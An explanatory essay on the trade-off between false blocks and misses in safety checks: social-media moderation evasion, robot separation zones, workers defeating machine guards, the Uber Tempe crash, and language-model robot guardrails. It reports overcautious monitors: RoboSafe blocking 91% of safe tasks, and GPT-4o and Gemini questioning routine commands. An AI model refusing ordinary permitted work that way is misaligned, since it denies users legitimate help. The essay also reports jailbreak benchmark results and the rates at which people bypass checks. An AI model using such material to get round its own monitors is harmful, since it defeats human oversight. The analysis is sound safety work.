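Many users try to avoid removals rather than appeal them. *Algospeak* means replacing words that people expect a moderation system to penalise, such as writing "unalive" for "kill". Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used it. The creators wanted to avoid moderation they saw as unjustified while still reaching their intended audience. One example was writing "le$bean" for "lesbian", even though the word "lesbian" breaks no rule. The creators described the moderation as inaccurate, seemingly random and biased against marginalised groups.

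Interviews can't show whether the substitutions work, because a creator who writes "le$bean" and whose video stays online doesn't know whether the ordinary word would have triggered a removal. Creators may therefore keep using substitutions they don't need, especially if the platform never explains why an earlier video disappeared or reached few viewers.

Stronger evidence shows that people can get harmful material past word-based filters. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater et al., 2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders. After Instagram restricted certain hashtags, users switched to misspelled versions, which became more complicated over time. The communities using these variants showed 15–30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts contained more content about self-harm. The restrictions failed to break up the communities,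 but they did not necessarily make anyone more extreme, because the most committed members may have been the most likely to follow the new tags.

Coded language becomes harder to moderate once harmless users adopt it. Suppose a new code word appears in 1,000 harmful posts and 1,000 harmless ones each day. If a filter blocks every post containing the word, half of the blocked posts are harmful. If users trying to avoid false blocks then put the word in another 98,000 harmless posts a day, only 1% are. The platform can ignore the word and let the harmful posts through, or block it and push everyone towards a new one. A classifier that reads the whole post may still distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones, but its developers have to keep collecting new examples as the vocabulary changes.

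Using a code word to avoid moderation can cause problems for harmless users even when it works. Someone searching for "suicide" may not find a post about recovery that uses only a substitute, and people who don't know the substitute may misunderstand the post. If the platform later links the code word to harmful posts, it may start removing recovery posts that use it too.

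## What industrial robots show

The longer a safety check on an industrial robot takes, the farther people must stay from the robot, and the more often it stops for someone who is in no danger. Engineers can measure the added distance in metres.

### How delay widens the protective zone

Some factories let people work beside robots without a fence. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot slows or stops when the person comes too close. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a layout with three areas. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green area, slows when they enter the yellow one and stops when they enter the red one.

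The method for calculating the minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. ISO has since moved most of its requirements into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot installations, which has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the 2016 document:

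S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

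Let v_h be the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, T_r the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. Then S_h = v_h × (T_r + T_s) and S_r = v_r × T_r. If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. Suppose also that the last three terms of the formula add up to 0.2 metres. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the robot stops, and the robot travels 0.10 metres before it brakes. The protective distance is therefore 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

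If the monitor takes 0.4 seconds longer, the person and the robot both keep moving during that time. This adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.4 = 1.04 metres, for a total of 2.13 metres. The zone has to be this wide even if the slower monitor is better at recognising danger.

Most of the extra stops will be false blocks. The formula assumes that the person walks straight at the robot while the robot moves towards them, but many people who enter the zone are only passing by. If they cross the floor in straight lines in random directions, the number who enter a circular zone is proportional to its diameter, and their total time inside is proportional to its area. The slower monitor would therefore cause about twice as many stops and nearly four times as much stopped time.

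A robot can shorten the distance by slowing down. If it brakes at the same steady rate from any speed, the example gives these protective distances:

| Robot speed | Monitor reacts in 0.1 seconds | Monitor reacts in 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.09 m | 2.13 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m | 1.53 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.51 m | 1.25 m |
| Almost stopped | 0.36 m | 1.00 m |

When a person is 1.09 metres away, the robot with the faster monitor can work at full speed, while the one with the slower monitor is limited to about 9 centimetres per second.

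Robots differ widely in how quickly they stop. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the robot took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, so the person's movement alone required 0.85 metres of separation. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 metres for the UR10e arm, leaving out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the arm stops from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds and travels only 0.05 metres. A robot braking steadily from that speed in that time would travel 0.25 metres.

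### What an adaptive zone can recover

According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, operators typically hold the robot at a constant speed low enough to be safe in the worst possible collision at that workplace, which makes every work cycle longer. A system that locates people can let the robot speed up when nobody is near.

In the example, an adaptive zone could recover roughly half the output lost to a fixed zone. The fixed zone stops the robot whenever someone is within 1.09 metres. The adaptive zone stops it only within 0.36 metres and lets it move faster as the person gets farther away. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere between those two distances, the robot with the adaptive zone averages about 53% of its full speed while they are there. With someone in that band for 10% of a shift, the robot would lose 10%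 of its output with the fixed zone and about 4.7% with the adaptive one. The estimate leaves out the time the robot needs to speed up again, and any stop that an operator has to clear by hand would lose more output.

Better sensing can let people get much closer to a working robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) contrasts light curtains, which stop the robot as soon as someone crosses a beam, with systems that calculate every position the person and the robot could reach in the time available. These systems can let a robot keep working while a person is only about 0.2 metres away, as long as they measure the person's position continuously.

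Robots can also avoid stops by planning for where people will be. The planner in *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) predicts where a person will move and accounts for the robot having to slow down near them. A separate safety controller still enforces the speed limit, so if the prediction is wrong, the robot loses time but the person has the same protection.

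Robots also stop when other robots or driverless carts enter the workspace to deliver parts. A monitor that recognises these machines could let work continue, but recognition takes time, which widens the zone. In the example, a monitor that needed the extra 0.4 seconds to tell carts from people would reduce the number of stops only if carts made up at least 49% of entries. To reduce the total stopped time, carts would have to make up at least 74%. These thresholds hold if carts and people move alike and the robot never needs to stop for a cart.

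A fence suits some work better. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers three ways to install a robot that fastens collars on an aircraft fuselage: behind a fence, with fixed sensors, or with a safety zone that moves with the robot. A fence keeps passers-by from stopping the robot. But some fasteners are hard to reach, and a worker who has to do those by hand can't work inside the fence while the robot is running.

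### Why workers defeat machine guards

Factory workers disable guards that get in their way, much as programmers switch off permission prompts. The best-known figure is that people had bridged, removed or otherwise disabled 37% of protective devices on machines in German metalworking firms. It comes from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study by the country's accident insurers.

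The 37% figure is an average of people's estimates, not a count of devices. According to the full German report, available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, 940 people answered the question in 2004, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of devices were permanently or temporarily defeated. The safety specialists employed by firms estimated just under a third.

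Inspectors also examined 202 machines with defeated guards. They included a machine when they noticed the problem or staff pointed it out, so the sample can't show how common the practice is, but it is better evidence of why people do it. The operators had usually disabled the guard themselves, which took about 12 minutes on average. They most often named faster work as the benefit, while others wanted to see what the machine was doing or clear faults more easily.

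On 30–40% of the machines where someone had defeated a guard to run the machine automatically or set it up, workers had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Training or punishing them wouldn't solve that problem, because the machine needs another operating mode or a better guard.

In 69% of the cases where workers had defeated a guard for a particular task, they left it that way when the machine went back to automatic running, although respondents thought 90% of the changes would be quick to reverse. Management tolerated the practice in almost 60% of cases and expected it in about 14%. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's technicians had shown staff how to defeat a guard.

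The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents. According to the report, the defeated guards did not cause all of these incidents, and there was no comparison group of machines with working guards. The figures therefore don't show how much more dangerous the machines had become.

Operators thought the danger was small. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated it 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it 4.23. The report suggests that people who have often worked this way without getting hurt come to believe that nothing will happen. But their experience is weak evidence when accidents are rare. If a defeated guard led to an injury once in 10,000 uses, a worker who used the machine 1,000 times would still have a 90% chance of never being hurt.

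#### The survey of 2020 to 2022

The insurers' research institute repeated the question in a wider range of industries. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024) reports answers from 839 people, most of them safety specialists. They estimated that guards had been bypassed on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%.

The 37% figure is a share of protective devices and the 27% figure is a share of machines, so the drop between them doesn't measure progress. A machine is counted if at least one of its devices is defeated. If every machine had two devices and each had an independent 37% chance of being defeated, about 60% of machines would be counted. The real decline could therefore be larger than it looks, but the two surveys also covered different industries and asked different people. Of the later respondents, 57% thought defeating protective devices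 had become less common over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common.

Workers seem to defeat guards more often when the guards interfere more with their work. Some 45% of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeat movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened, compared with 15% for light barriers, pressure mats and two-hand controls. DGUV explains that workers usually find these devices less disruptive, though some may also be harder to bypass. Workers most often defeat guards to find and clear faults, which 63% of respondents mentioned, followed by setting up and repairing machines. For all these tasks, they may need to watch the machine move from close up.

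Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a manager had been aware of a defeated guard. In firms where managers had tolerated this at least once, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Respondents in those firms also reported accidents caused by defeated guards about twice as often (36.8% compared with 17.9%). Tolerance may encourage the practice, but managers are also more likely to come across a defeated guard in a firm that has many of them. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022) concludes that managers are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

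The national accident total is less certain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) is a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. It attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated guards and cites this survey. But the survey asked only whether respondents' firms had ever had such an accident, not how many, so the figure must come from some further calculation.

### Handing control to a simpler program

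A robot can sometimes keep operating when its monitor detects danger. In *runtime assurance*, a fast, simple controller takes over from a complex one before the machine leaves a region that engineers have shown to be safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common version called the Simplex architecture. Engineers verify the backup controller and the switch, so the main controller can be too complex to verify. In an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

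In the switching rule from *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the monitor predicts the machine's state one time step after the main controller's command. If that state is inside the safe region, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller's command replaces it.

The safe region has to leave out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A robot one centimetre from a wall hasn't hit it, but at full speed it can no longer stop. If a robot moves towards a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate a, the safe region contains only distances of at least

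v² / (2a).

The robot in the earlier example moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.15 metres to stop. If a heavy load could reduce its braking to 2 metres per second squared and the monitor has no data on the load, the monitor has to allow for the heavy one and switch at 0.25 metres. The robot then loses 10 centimetres of usable space whenever it carries a light load. A safety proof has to cover the worst case it allows for, so any uncertainty about the robot or its surroundings shrinks the region.

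*Control barrier functions* limit how fast a machine may approach the edge of the safe region. Let h be the remaining distance to the edge. The rule is

dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where α is a number the engineer chooses. For a robot moving straight towards the edge, this means that its speed can be at most α × h. With α = 1 per second and half a metre left, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, although the brakes could stop the robot in that distance from about 1.8 metres per second. Raising α to 2 doubles the limit. Here α works much like the threshold of a classifier, and some of the caution comes from the engineer's choice of α as well as from physics.

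*Reachability analysis* calculates all the positions a machine or person could reach within a given time. To keep the calculation manageable, programs often enclose these positions in simple shapes, such as boxes, that also contain unreachable positions. The excess can grow with each step, which engineers call the wrapping effect. For example, an upright square must have at least twice the area of a square turned by 45 degrees to contain it. Three such steps would enlarge the area eightfold, and the robot would stop for people who could not get in its way.

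*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares these methods by how strong their guarantees are, how much they restrict performance, how much computing they need and how hard they are to certify. It finds that barrier functions can cause chattering (rapid back-and-forth corrections), and that both barrier functions and reachability analysis need considerable computation while the machine is running. The paper recommends Simplex when computing power and time are short, though its own proposal is a Simplex design. A more exact calculation can make the safe region larger, but if it takes too long, the slower reaction cancels the gain.

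Simplex resembles Anthropic's fallback for blocked requests, except that engineers have verified the robot's backup for the situations in which it takes over.

### Robots that follow instructions in words

Developers now use language models, some of which also process images, to turn spoken or written instructions into robot actions. A distance sensor can't detect the danger in an instruction to heat a sealed can, so these robots also need a monitor that checks what the instruction means. The model's own refusals may not be enough. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusals a model has learned in text do not always carry over when it controls a robot.

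Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six such monitors in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, using a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They counted false blocks on 300 safe tasks and misses on 300 dangerous tasks disguised with five attack methods. The table shows results for some of the text-only versions of the monitors.

| Monitor | What it checks | Safe tasks blocked | Attacks missed | Added time per safe task |
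|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 3.4% | 80.5% | Almost none |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction | 2.7% | 40.0% | Under 1 second |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The finished plan | 21.7% | 44.4% | Under 1 second |
| EMBGuard | The finished plan | 31.1% | 38.0% | Under 1 second |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with a language model | 91.0% | 7.2% | 22.8 seconds |

RoboSafe, the slowest monitor, missed the fewest attacks but blocked safe tasks almost as often as dangerous ones. It was the worst at telling the two apart, with a separation d′ of only about 0.1 in the bell-curve model, compared with about 2.2 for Llama Guard when it checked the instruction. The robot completed 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a monitor.

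RoboSafe checks every action, so its errors add up over a task. If a task takes ten actions and errors are independent, a false-block rate of 21% per action would interrupt 91% of tasks. AgentSpec also checks every action but rarely interrupts a safe task, because its fixed rules flag few actions, safe or unsafe.

Adding camera images made the monitors block less often. When Llama Guard checked finished plans, images cut its false blocks from 21.7% to 11.7% but raised its misses from 44.4% to 66.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images, which mostly show ordinary household objects, dilute the warning signs in the text.

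Language-model monitors with these delays are too slow to prevent collisions. At the speeds in the earlier example, even the 0.12-second delay of the fastest Llama Guard or EMBGuard version would add about 0.3 metres to the protective distance. If RoboSafe's 22.8 seconds were spread evenly over ten actions, each check would add nearly 6 metres. The language model can instead check the instruction before the robot starts moving, while a fast distance sensor triggers the protective stop.

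#### Asking instead of refusing

A monitor can also ask the user for missing information. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which uses a language model to list the possible hazards of a command. Fixed rules then determine whether SafeGate authorises the command, rejects it or asks a question. The researchers compared SafeGate with four other systems on 230 written tasks.

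| System | Safe tasks accepted | Unsafe tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini mostly responded with questions to the safe tasks they didn't accept, treating routine commands such as fetching a towel from a shelf as if something important were missing. Answering one question takes a user a few seconds. But if a robot responded to about half of all harmless commands with a question, as GPT-4o did, its user would probably start answering without thinking.

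SafeGate blocked only 6 of 83 safe tasks, and in 4 of those cases it asked a question. But it may ask too rarely. When a command was ambiguous and the correct response was to ask for more information, SafeGate did so only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. It missed none of the 100 unsafe tasks, but a sample of that size is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. The same researchers designed both SafeGate and the test.

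RoboGuard's results show how much such figures depend on who runs the test. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the paper by RoboGuard's developers, reported that it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% without making the robot worse at safe ones. In SafeGate's test, RoboGuard accepted 39% of unsafe tasks and blocked a quarter of safe ones. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, 24% of attacks still ended in the harmful outcome, and RoboGuard added 7.6 seconds to each safe task. The later tests used different tasks and attacks, and RoboGuard relies on safety rules written in advance. It may work well where those rules fit but poorly in a household or for a command its developers did not anticipate.

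## What automatic braking and driverless cars show

A factory robot that stops unnecessarily reduces production, but a car that does so can be hit from behind. The car's monitor therefore has to weigh the danger of braking needlessly against the danger of failing to brake, often with only a second or two to act. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its developers had weakened its emergency braking to avoid false alarms, though the link between that decision and the death is less direct than it first appears.

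### The decision to brake

*Automatic emergency braking* applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not braked hard enough. The system estimates the *time to collision*, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car approaches it. A car moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds.

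As with the robot approaching a wall, the stopping distance is v² / (2a), where a is the braking rate. Dividing it by the speed v gives the shortest time to collision at which braking can still prevent the crash:

v / (2a).

On a dry road, a car can brake at roughly 8.8 metres per second squared, or 0.9 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To avoid a collision, it must start braking 0.8 seconds before impact at 50 kilometres per hour, 1.3 seconds before at 80, and 2 seconds before at 130. Real systems need slightly longer because brakes take time to reach full force.

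A faster car has to brake earlier, when a collision is less certain. At 80 kilometres per hour, it must start braking 1.3 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, so the car has to start braking while the pedestrian is still 1.8 metres outside its path and could stop at the kerb.

The sensors also have to be extremely reliable. If a system reassesses the road ten times a second and its owner drives 400 hours a year, it makes 14.4 million assessments a year. One false alarm per million would then cause about 14 needless stops. Waiting for several readings to agree would prevent many of these, but it would leave less time to brake.

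The danger of a false stop depends on how hard and how long the car brakes. In the table, two cars travel at 80 kilometres per hour. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared until both cars are moving at the same speed.

| False braking by the car in front | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| 0.25 g for 2 seconds | 4.5 m |
| 0.9 g for 1 second | 15 m |
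| 0.9 g for 2 seconds | 35 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 22 metres and would crash only in the last case. At half a second, the gap is 11 metres, and even one second of hard braking would cause a crash.

The threshold formula therefore requires stronger evidence for braking hard when another vehicle is close behind. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop on an empty road, the car should brake when the chance of a collision is above about 0.1%. If a lorry close behind makes the false stop 50 times worse, the threshold rises to about 5%.

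### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

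| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
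| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian would keep walking across the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Because of these faults, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed before the system detected an emergency.

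#### One second without braking

Uber capped the car's braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The employee could also take over during that second, but the system did not alert them that it had begun.

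Uber told the NTSB that it had added this pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. In Tempe, the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before.

Even then, the car did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard emergency braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres per hour.

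Removing the pause alone would probably have changed little. The collision was already unavoidable within Uber's braking limits when the pause began, so the car would still only have slowed gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as the limits allowed from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to 50–55 kilometres per hour. If the car could also have reached a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared immediately, the impact speed would have been about 28 kilometres per hour.

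#### The Volvo's own braking system

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In 2018 KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, cited the NTSB's preliminary findings and reported that the disabled feature was the reason the car had not slowed down. Uber may not have disabled this system to prevent false alarms, as it had its own.

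The final report gives different reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Only the one-second pause is evidence that concern about false alarms weakened the car's protection.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in the UK, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

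In Volvo's simulation, braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from what each system did after recognising the danger. In the simulated cases where the car avoided the pedestrian, slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

#### The employee in the driver's seat

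Uber relied on the employee to cover the gaps in the automatic system. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had made inattention more likely. People tend to monitor an automated system less carefully when it usually works, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The employee had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars. Cameras faced the drivers, but Uber seldom checked the recordings.

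#### What the NTSB established

The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also found that not having the system brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous. It was less critical of the pause, which it said "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system expected to make errors.

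Uber said it added the pause because it was concerned about false alarms, and according to the car's data, the pause took up most of the time left after the system recognised the emergency. But the braking calculation gives little support for the inference that the woman would have lived without the pause, unless Uber had also changed its other rules.

It is also unclear how serious the false alarms were. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking could explain some of these, but the NTSB does not give their causes, and drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reason.

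After the crash, Uber gradually removed the pause and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour, down from 72, and had improved how the software predicted people's paths. A slower car can wait longer before braking, so this result does not show that the pause was unnecessary at the higher speed.

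### False braking in ordinary cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, estimates that automatic braking in ordinary cars halves front-to-rear crashes and reduces crashes with pedestrians by 25–27%. These figures do not show how often the systems brake when there is no hazard, which drivers call *phantom braking*.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued a rule in 2024 that requires automatic braking in new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* includes two tests for false braking:

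- A car drives at 80 kilometres per hour towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover trenches at roadworks.
- A car drives between two stationary vehicles, one in each neighbouring lane, with a gap of 4.5 metres between them.

In both tests, the system may slow the car by at most 0.25 g beyond any braking by the driver. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from the effects of wind and tyre friction, and that braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash. The following-distance example supports the claim about crashes, since two seconds of braking at that level shortened the gap by only 4.5 metres.

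Carmakers and their suppliers objected that two tests cannot cover every cause of false braking. One suppliers' group argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and that sensors no longer have the weaknesses these tests check for. NHTSA agreed that the tests are far from comprehensive but kept them as a minimum, partly to stop old faults from returning in new designs. It also warned that it may treat excessive false braking as a safety defect even if a car passes both tests.

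The rule is much stricter about misses. In each pedestrian test, the car gets only one attempt and must not touch the dummy. Of the 2023 models that the insurance institute had rated by June of that year, 17% avoided the dummy in every daytime test and 11% in every night-time test.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, proposed allowing contact at up to 25 kilometres per hour in the faster tests, partly to reduce false braking. NHTSA refused because it considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed. The proposal would have given the system little extra time to decide whether to brake. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.9 g would have to start braking 0.94 seconds before it would otherwise hit the pedestrian to stop completely, or 0.78 seconds before to slow to 25. In the extra 0.16 seconds, a pedestrian walks about 20 centimetres.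 That may be enough to settle a few doubtful cases, but the car might hit the pedestrian as a result.

#### No off switch

Factory workers and programmers often disable checks that interrupt them. NHTSA's rule makes this harder in cars by banning any control whose only purpose is to turn off automatic braking, with an exception for law enforcement. A manufacturer may still let another setting, such as a towing mode, disable it if the system can't work safely with a trailer.

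The ban protects pedestrians, who have no say in whether a driver switches the system off. But it leaves drivers with no quick remedy if a faulty system keeps braking for no reason. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, quote the Alliance's president as saying the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

#### The rule in 2026

The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, as Harris and colleagues explain.

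On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. In 2024 it said that many manufacturers were very close to meeting the standard. NHTSA now says in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology has progressed less than expected, and that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers, but it does not give false braking as the main reason for the delay. The 2029 deadline still applies until the agency adopts the proposal.

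*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. A two-year delay could therefore result in more than 700 additional deaths if no manufacturer met the standard early, though some probably will.

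### Driverless taxis in a power cut

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat to overrule a false stop. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city. Many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

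Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes tow trucks removing the cars for hours and quotes a report that some had blocked emergency vehicles. In an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped cars could delay rescuers across a city.

Waymo's cars already had a reasonable rule for a broken traffic light. *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (Friedman, 2025) reports that they treat it as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, but that the company said the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions.

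Scale matters because the cars can all run into difficulty at once. Axios points to the danger of driverless taxis losing contact with the people who assist them remotely. Even if the connection works, there may be too few people to help. Suppose each of 1,000 cars normally needs one minute of help every two hours, which keeps about eight people busy. If a power cut means a third of the cars need a minute of help every five minutes, the company needs about 70 people. If it has fewer, some cars have to wait for help, and those stopped in junctions make it harder for the rest to move.

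Such an evening would barely raise a company's yearly rate of false stops per kilometre. But 300 cars that stop needlessly on the same evening can block a city's streets, whereas one such stop a day for 300 days is a minor nuisance to a few drivers. A driverless taxi company therefore also needs to know how many of its cars could stop at the same time.

### When stopping is not the safe choice

Rules for driverless cars often require that a car can bring itself to a reasonably safe state, called a *minimal risk condition*, if its driving system fails. Arizona's 2018 order on driverless testing, quoted in the NTSB report, gives a complete stop as an example. A complete stop is usually safe at the kerb, but not in the middle of a junction or in front of a fire engine. A better default would be to clear the junction slowly and then park, if the car's sensors still work well enough. If they don't,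 stopping at once may be the least dangerous option.

An emergency braking system can also respond gradually as its confidence grows. In Tempe, the Uber car was about 72 metres from the point of impact 3.8 seconds before the crash, when its software began switching between classifications of the woman. If the car had braked at only 0.25 g from then on, it would have reached the point of impact about 1.5 seconds later than it did, at roughly 25 kilometres per hour. At a normal walking pace, she would have moved about two metres farther by then, probably enough to get clear.

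Light braking would have been far less dangerous than an emergency stop if the object had turned out to be harmless. But a car that slowed whenever it could not classify an object reliably might brake many times on an ordinary journey, which would annoy its passengers and the drivers behind. How well light braking would work depends on how often the car's classification of an object changes when there is no danger.

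## Whether loosening a check makes a system safer

A looser check lets more harm through, but people are also less likely to switch it off. If a monitor catches a share r of the harm it examines, and a share b of use bypasses it, the share of all harm it stops is

r × (1 − b).

Suppose a strict setting catches 95% of harm in the use it monitors, but 25% of use bypasses it. It stops 0.95 × 0.75, or 71%, of all harm. If a looser setting catches 85% and only 5% of use bypasses it, it stops 0.85 × 0.95, or 81%. The strict setting would stop more harm than the looser one only if less than 15% of use bypassed it. These numbers are illustrative, though a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions do start in bypass mode. Anthropic hasn't reported how that share changes with the monitor's strictness.

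Loosening a check too much can also make a system less safe. The next table uses the bell-curve model with a separation d′ of 3. It assumes that the bypass share rises in proportion to the false-block rate and reaches 25% at 95% recall.

| Recall | False-block rate | Share of use that bypasses | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25% | 71% | 28% |
| 95% | 8.8% | 25% | 71% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 12% | 79% |
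| 85% | 2.5% | 7% | 79% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 4% | 76% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 2% | 69% |

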